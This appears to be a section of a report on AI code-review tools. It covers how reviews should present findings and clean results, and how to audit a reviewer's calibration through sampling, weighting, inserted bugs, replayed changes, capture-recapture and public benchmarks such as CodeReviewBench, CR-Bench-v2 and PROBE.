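The table lists recommendations that follow from this evidence, and how far the studies described here have tested them.

| Recommendation | Basis | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report findings during code review | Facebook's fix rate rose from near zero to over 70% | Tested, but other conditions also changed |
| Point to the code that probably needs changing | Predicted edits saved time compared with improbable tokens | Tested on 30 programmers, with unusually good predictions |
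| Suggest a fix or a next step | Interviews, and Google's survey about ready-made fixes | Developers want it, but its separate effect is untested |
| Name the event and the outcome window | Acceptance, fixes and correctness can have different probabilities | Inference |
| Show evidence that the developer can check | Developers misjudge reports they don't understand | Inference |
| State what the reviewer did not examine | A clean review covers only what the reviewer looked at | Inference |
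| Give a number only after checking it against outcomes | Calibrated confidence had almost no skill at predicting acceptance | Inference from a tested failure |
| Never present a clean review as a guarantee | The chance that flaws remain depends on the code and the detection rate | Follows from the calculation, but its effect on developers is untested |

The next two examples apply these recommendations to an invented online shop. All the figures are invented too. The first is a report on one finding:

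> **A repeated request can refund an order twice** (refunds.py, line 88). The attached test sends the same refund request twice for a $40 order. The new code pays out $80, while the old code rejects the second request. I suggest checking the request's ID before paying. With this fix, the new test and all existing tests pass. The chance that this is a real bug is about 90%, based on the last 240 findings of this type that came with a failing test. Maintainers confirmed 216 of them, each within 30 days. I have not examined whether the payment company blocks duplicate refunds.

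The developer can run the test without trusting the 90%. The number still helps the developer decide which finding to check first, and it comes with the event, the outcome window and the number of past cases. With 240 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 93%. If the team had confirmed 9 of only 10 cases, the interval would be about 60% to 98%, and it would be better to give the counts without a percentage. The last line lists what could still make the finding a false alarm.

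The second is a report on a clean review:

> The reviewer finished and reported no problems, but the code may still have some. It examined all 6 changed files and the 14 functions that call the changed code, and all 212 existing tests passed. It did not examine the payment library, the database update script, or how the code behaves when many customers order at once. This version of the reviewer, with the same settings, reported no problems in 1,500 similar changes, and developers traced a bug to 45 of them (3%) within six months of merging. There is no tested estimate of the chance that the code has an undiscovered vulnerability.

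The first line shows that the review finished, so nobody mistakes a failed run for a clean one. The 3% includes only bugs that developers found and traced within six months, so the true share of defective changes is probably higher. It is also an average over similar changes, and the database script that the reviewer skipped could make this one riskier. A developer who reads the report knows to check that script before approving the change.

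## How calibration can be measured and audited

The two example reports include past results, such as 45 bugs traced to 1,500 changes with clean reviews. A team gets such figures from an audit, which compares the probabilities a reviewer gave with what experts find when they examine the same code. The arithmetic is easy, but the result can be badly wrong if the auditors sample the wrong cases or the people being audited can influence which cases count.

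### The steps of an audit

1. Write down the event and the outcome window.
2. Log every score as soon as the reviewer produces it, with a copy of the code and the version of the model.
3. After the logging ends, draw a random sample from each group of cases.
4. Have experts judge the sample without seeing the scores.
5. Weight the results by the size of each group, then report observed rates, Brier scores and skill scores with intervals, overall and by group.

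The definition of the event has to settle ambiguous cases in advance. Sashiko, the AI reviewer for Linux kernel changes, also reads the code around each change. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 of its findings by their wording, and about 9% discussed problems that predated the change. Such a finding can be right if the event is "this is a real bug" but wrong if the event is "this change introduces a bug".

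The log has to include suppressed findings and clean reviews. With only the posted comments, auditors can estimate precision but not recall. They also need the score from the original run, because a second run may produce a different one. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports that 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs became acceptances when the reviews were repeated.

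Recording a tool's version prevents results from old and new versions from being averaged into a score that describes neither. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracks how developers on GitHub respond to comments from AI reviewers. One tool, Qodo, changed versions during the study. Two-thirds of its data came from the old version, which scored 13 percentage points lower than the new one.

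If auditors draw the sample after the scores are logged, no one can single out the audited cases for extra computing time or a more careful prompt.

Experts who judge whether a change is defective should not know whether the AI reviewer flagged it. Experts who judge a finding have to read it, but they don't need to see its score. They also should not judge their own work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that programmers typically rated their own critiques of code higher than independent raters did.

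More than one expert should label each case, because experts can disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three experienced developers labeled the same 60 review comments, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. It also helps to record why an expert objects to a change. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes and gave the main reason for each rejection, such as a failure of the core function or poor code quality. With these reasons recorded, an auditor can count core-function failures as defects and exclude rejections for poor code quality.

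AI judges are cheaper, but some rate comments as useful more readily than others. Pereira and colleagues gave the same comments from nine review systems to three AI judges. For every system, GPT-5.4 rated the most comments as useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated the fewest. A team that switches judges between two audits could mistake the difference between judges for a change in the reviewer.

### Weighting the sample

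Suppose a tool flags 1,000 changes and clears 9,000. Auditors examine 100 of the flagged changes and 300 of the cleared ones.

| Group | Changes | Examined | Found defective | Estimated defective in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Cleared | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |

The tool flagged an estimated 600 of 690 defective changes, a recall of about 87%. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give 60 flagged changes among 63 defective ones and overstate recall as 95%, because each flagged change in the sample represents 10 changes, while each cleared one represents 30.

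The same weights apply to the other measures. Suppose the tool gave every flagged change a 75% chance of being defective and every cleared change a 0.5% chance. With weights, the Brier score is about 0.035 and the skill score is about 0.45. Without them, the Brier score is 0.073, because flagged changes are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

The 87% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three missed defects. A 95% confidence interval for the defect rate among cleared changes runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 19 and 260 missed defects in the whole group. Recall could therefore be from about 70% to 97%, even if the figure of 600 were exact. Examining 3,000 cleared changes and finding 30 defective would narrow the recall range to about 82% to 91%.

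In the audit, the flagged changes had an observed defect rate of 60%, with an interval of about 50% to 70%, so the stated 75% is too high. For the cleared changes, the stated 0.5% is half the observed rate but well inside the interval, so the auditors can't tell whether it is too low. That number matters most for deciding which changes can skip human review.

Auditors miss defects too. If they catch only three-quarters of the defects in cleared changes, the 3 they found imply a total of 4, and the estimated recall falls to 83%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows how to estimate a defect rate from the results of two imperfect inspectors, and explains that recording which defects both found should make the estimate more precise.

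### How many cases an audit needs

To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a defect rate of about 1% among cleared changes, measured to within half a percentage point, that is about 1,500. Checking whether findings scored at 80% are real 80% of the time, to within 5 points, takes only about 250.

A team may instead want evidence that the defect rate is below some limit. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no defects in *n* cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. So if auditors check 3,000 cleared changes and find no defects, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If the auditors find one defect, they need about 4,700 cases for the same conclusion.

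Even a reviewer with a true defect rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires no defects in 3,000 changes.

These numbers apply to each group separately, so a team that wants to measure the 1% rate this closely in five programming languages needs about 7,500 cases. Programmers in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer, usually a short program. At that speed, the 1,500 cases for one language would take about 1,250 hours.

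Results by group are still useful because an average can hide large differences. Zhang and colleagues found that F1 was nearly 28 percentage points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50 lines, mostly because the tools missed more in large changes.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Several findings in one change may all be wrong for the same reason, so 500 findings from 100 changes contain less information than 500 findings from 500 changes. Pereira and colleagues handle this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole changes, each with all its comments, and measuring how much the results vary.

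### Inserted bugs

An auditor can save the experts' time by using code whose bugs are already known, and the most direct way to get such code is to insert the bugs. OpenAI did this in 2024 to train and test CriticGPT, an early model for criticizing code (McAleese et al., 2024). Paid programmers added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and recorded each one as if they had caught it in a review. Programmers then compared critiques of the altered code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did.

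Tests with inserted bugs still have the same biases, even though newer models have long since replaced CriticGPT. One bias comes from how the bugs are chosen. OpenAI asked its programmers to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although it did not strictly enforce this. A bug that the critic finds with probability *r* passes the check with probability 1 − *r*³. Suppose the critic would find half the candidate bugs 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. Of these, 27% of the easier bugs and 88% of the harder ones pass the check, so the measured recall falls to about 59%.

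McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs they inserted were quite different from the errors models naturally make. These bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average than bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. A less careful test can have the opposite bias, because someone who inserts bugs quickly may choose obvious ones, such as a reversed comparison.

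The tester also chooses the base rate of bugs, so scores calibrated on the test need the odds correction described earlier before a team applies them to real changes. That correction may fail when inserted and natural bugs differ this much. Programs without an inserted bug may contain natural ones, so some apparent false alarms may be real bugs.

### Replaying old changes

Auditors can also run a reviewer on old changes whose bugs are now known. This is easy in Linux, where tags link fixes to the faulty changes. *Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026) reports a test on 1,000 recent bugs with such tags, in which Sashiko found 53% using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s. With 1,000 cases, the sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, so the main doubts are about what the test covers.

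Human reviewers score zero on this test because it contains only bugs they missed. The tool's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, suggests that Sashiko is therefore "in some sense" already above the human level, but the test doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Sashiko would also find. If human reviewers catch 80 of every 100 bugs before a merge, the test covers at most the other 20, and Sashiko might miss many of the 80. However, Gushchin points out that some of the 1,000 bugs, such as tricky build failures, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could be expected to reach 100%.

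Every change in the test is defective, so the test gives no information about false alarms, as iabervon objected on LWN. The documentation puts the false-alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false alarms as a gray zone. Gushchin asked kernel developers for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" on which any complaint would be a false alarm. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, doubted that such commits exist, and Gushchin agreed that this is why the problem is so hard. Having experts judge a random sample avoids this problem, because they can decide whether each complaint is right without first certifying the whole change as perfect.

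*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a replay, which scores AI findings in old code against later fixes, can count many real bugs as false alarms. The study used 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and 2,457 bugs that were present then and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searched the old code for bugs. The best configuration found 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and no configuration had more than 8.1% of its findings match a fixed bug. Yet a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug, confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings. An agent that gave its findings an 85% chance of being real would therefore have looked overconfident by almost 80 percentage points in the replay.

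The known bugs can be wrong as well. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of theirs by hand, they rejected 12.

A model may have seen the later fix during training, so *SWE-PRBench* (2026) recommends testing each model only on changes merged after its training data ends. Paina and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing bugs that maintainers fixed early in the 18 months with bugs they fixed late. They found no sign of it in the models whose training cutoff is public.

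### Estimating the total from several reviewers

None of these methods counts the bugs that nobody knows about. Capture-recapture, the method behind the earlier estimate of remaining flaws from two reviewers, tries to do so. Biologists use it to count animals by seeing how many from a first catch turn up in a second. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, and *m* bugs are on both lists, a version suited to small counts estimates the total as

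N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the earlier example, with 20 bugs on each list and 10 on both, this gives an estimate of about 39 bugs instead of 40. If only 5 bugs were on both lists, the estimate would be about 73, so a few doubtful matches can change it a lot.

Researchers have long applied the method to software inspections by people, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Eick and colleagues used it on 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later used four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, so they could compare the estimates with the true counts. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) identifies the need for at least four inspectors as the main practical problem.

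The larger problem with AI reviewers is that they tend to find the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on the same code. On average, 57% of one run's findings also appeared in another run. From this overlap, capture-recapture would give an estimate that each run finds about 57% of all the bugs. But each run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Some of the overlap may consist of shared false alarms, which the method counts as bugs found twice.

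Using a different model may not help much. When all nine Luna runs found a fixed bug, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with only 5% when all nine runs missed it. Capture-recapture would therefore underestimate the number of remaining bugs, as in the earlier example with easy and hard flaws.

More runs may not reveal the total either. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pooled repeated AI readings to look for a point where new findings stop. Additional readings added fewer new findings, but the running total did not meet the researchers' criterion for leveling off, so they reported no limit.

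### Feedback loops and tuning to the test

When developers act on a reviewer's warnings, they change the outcomes that auditors later measure. Suppose the reviewer correctly gives 100 changes a 60% chance of being defective, and developers fix 50 of the 60 defective ones before merging. Only 10 of the merged changes then have bugs, so the reviewer looks overconfident by 50 percentage points because developers acted on its warnings. If the team recalibrates the reviewer on those outcomes, it will give similar changes a 10% chance. Developers may then ignore the warnings and merge the bugs.

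To avoid this, the experts should judge the version of the code that the reviewer scored, not the merged version. The calibration curve should use the same judgments.

Tuning can also make a reviewer look better than it is. A vendor might have 20 settings, each with a true defect rate of 1% among the changes it clears, and test each on a different sample of 300 cleared changes. Any one setting has about a 5% chance of showing no missed defects, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 63%. If one does and the vendor publishes only that result, customers will see a perfect record from a setting that is no better than the others. Sashiko's improvement from the low 30s to 53% came partly from better prompts and partly from better models. If its developers chose the prompts by their results on the same 1,000 bugs, some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

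The settings should be chosen on one set of cases and audited on another that nobody has used. Each new round of tuning needs a fresh audit sample.

### Who chooses the denominator

A dispute over Sashiko shows how much a success rate can depend on what it counts. In March 2026, Andrew Morton, who manages the kernel's memory code, counted authors' replies to emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko's reviews. In 22 replies, the author agreed the change needed alterations, and in 2 the author disagreed. One reply was unclear, and roughly 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Morton called this "a really high hit rate". Stoakes answered that the data did not support that conclusion.

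| What the rate counts | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews that led to alterations, out of those with a clear reply | 92% |
| Reviews that led to alterations, out of all 35, assuming 10 had no reply | 63% |
| Individual comments that were valid, by Stoakes's rough estimate | about 50% |

The first two rates count a review as a success if even one of its comments was right. The third is more relevant to a developer who has to check every comment, but it is one maintainer's impression. Others were more satisfied. According to a message in the kernel discussion *Stop false review statements*, the ext4 file system developers tried Sashiko privately and decided that its false-alarm rate was low enough to have its reviews sent to their mailing list. The actual rate can't be inferred from their decision.

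A vendor can also improve its rate by leaving out failed runs, large changes or comments that nobody answered. Some exclusions are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues found no human activity after the AI review in more than half of the changes they collected, so those changes had no response to measure. Their standard filters keep 41% of the data, and their scores apply only to that part. An audit should therefore publish how many cases it excluded at each step, as Zhang and colleagues do.

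Public scores also give vendors a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues list five ways to manipulate their scores: using a tool mainly in favorable projects, writing comments to suit the AI judge, flooding reviews with low-effort suggestions, creating projects that lower competitors' scores, and exploiting known measurement dates. They limit the first by counting at most 50 changes for each combination of author, project and tool. None of their defenses is complete, and they expect to add more as new tricks appear.

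### What public benchmarks report

Public benchmarks for AI code review mostly measure which bugs a tool finds and how many of its comments are useful. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, found that each vendor used its own data and came out ahead. Jai works for one of these vendors and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The benchmarks also have different rules. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes one test that counts only whether a tool catches a single known bug in each change, so unrelated false alarms do not affect the score.

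| Benchmark | Main measures | What counts as the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeReviewBench | Precision, recall and combinations of the two | Developers' responses, and issues labeled by experts |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Share of known defects found, share of comments that are useful | One known defect in each change, and AI judges |
| PROBE | Precision, recall and F1 | Bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months |

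None of these measures tests calibration, and a tool can do well on one while doing badly on another. In CR-Bench-v2, Google's Gemini Code Assist wrote useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Newer models may do better. These shares count only known defects, so finding other real defects does not raise them.

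CodeReviewBench is the largest of the three, with more than 500,000 analyzed changes. Its rankings also depend on the measure. Ten of the 15 ranked tools are in the top five on at least one of five measures, which are precision, recall and three combinations of the two. A smaller part uses 50 changes with issues that experts labeled. In 41 cases, at least three independent tools raised the same concern where the experts had listed nothing, and all 20 tools missed the same six issues that the experts had listed. Most of the benchmark's researchers work for Martian, which runs it, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

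Researchers publish calibration results for code models. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* and *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* both report ECE and Brier scores.

The public benchmarks could add similar results without being rebuilt. PROBE already asks agents for a confidence score with each finding, so its researchers could compare those scores with its judges' verdicts. CodeReviewBench could add such results only if the review tools published their confidence scores, as OpenAI's script for self-hosted reviews does. Even then, its main data would test those scores only against how often developers act on a comment.
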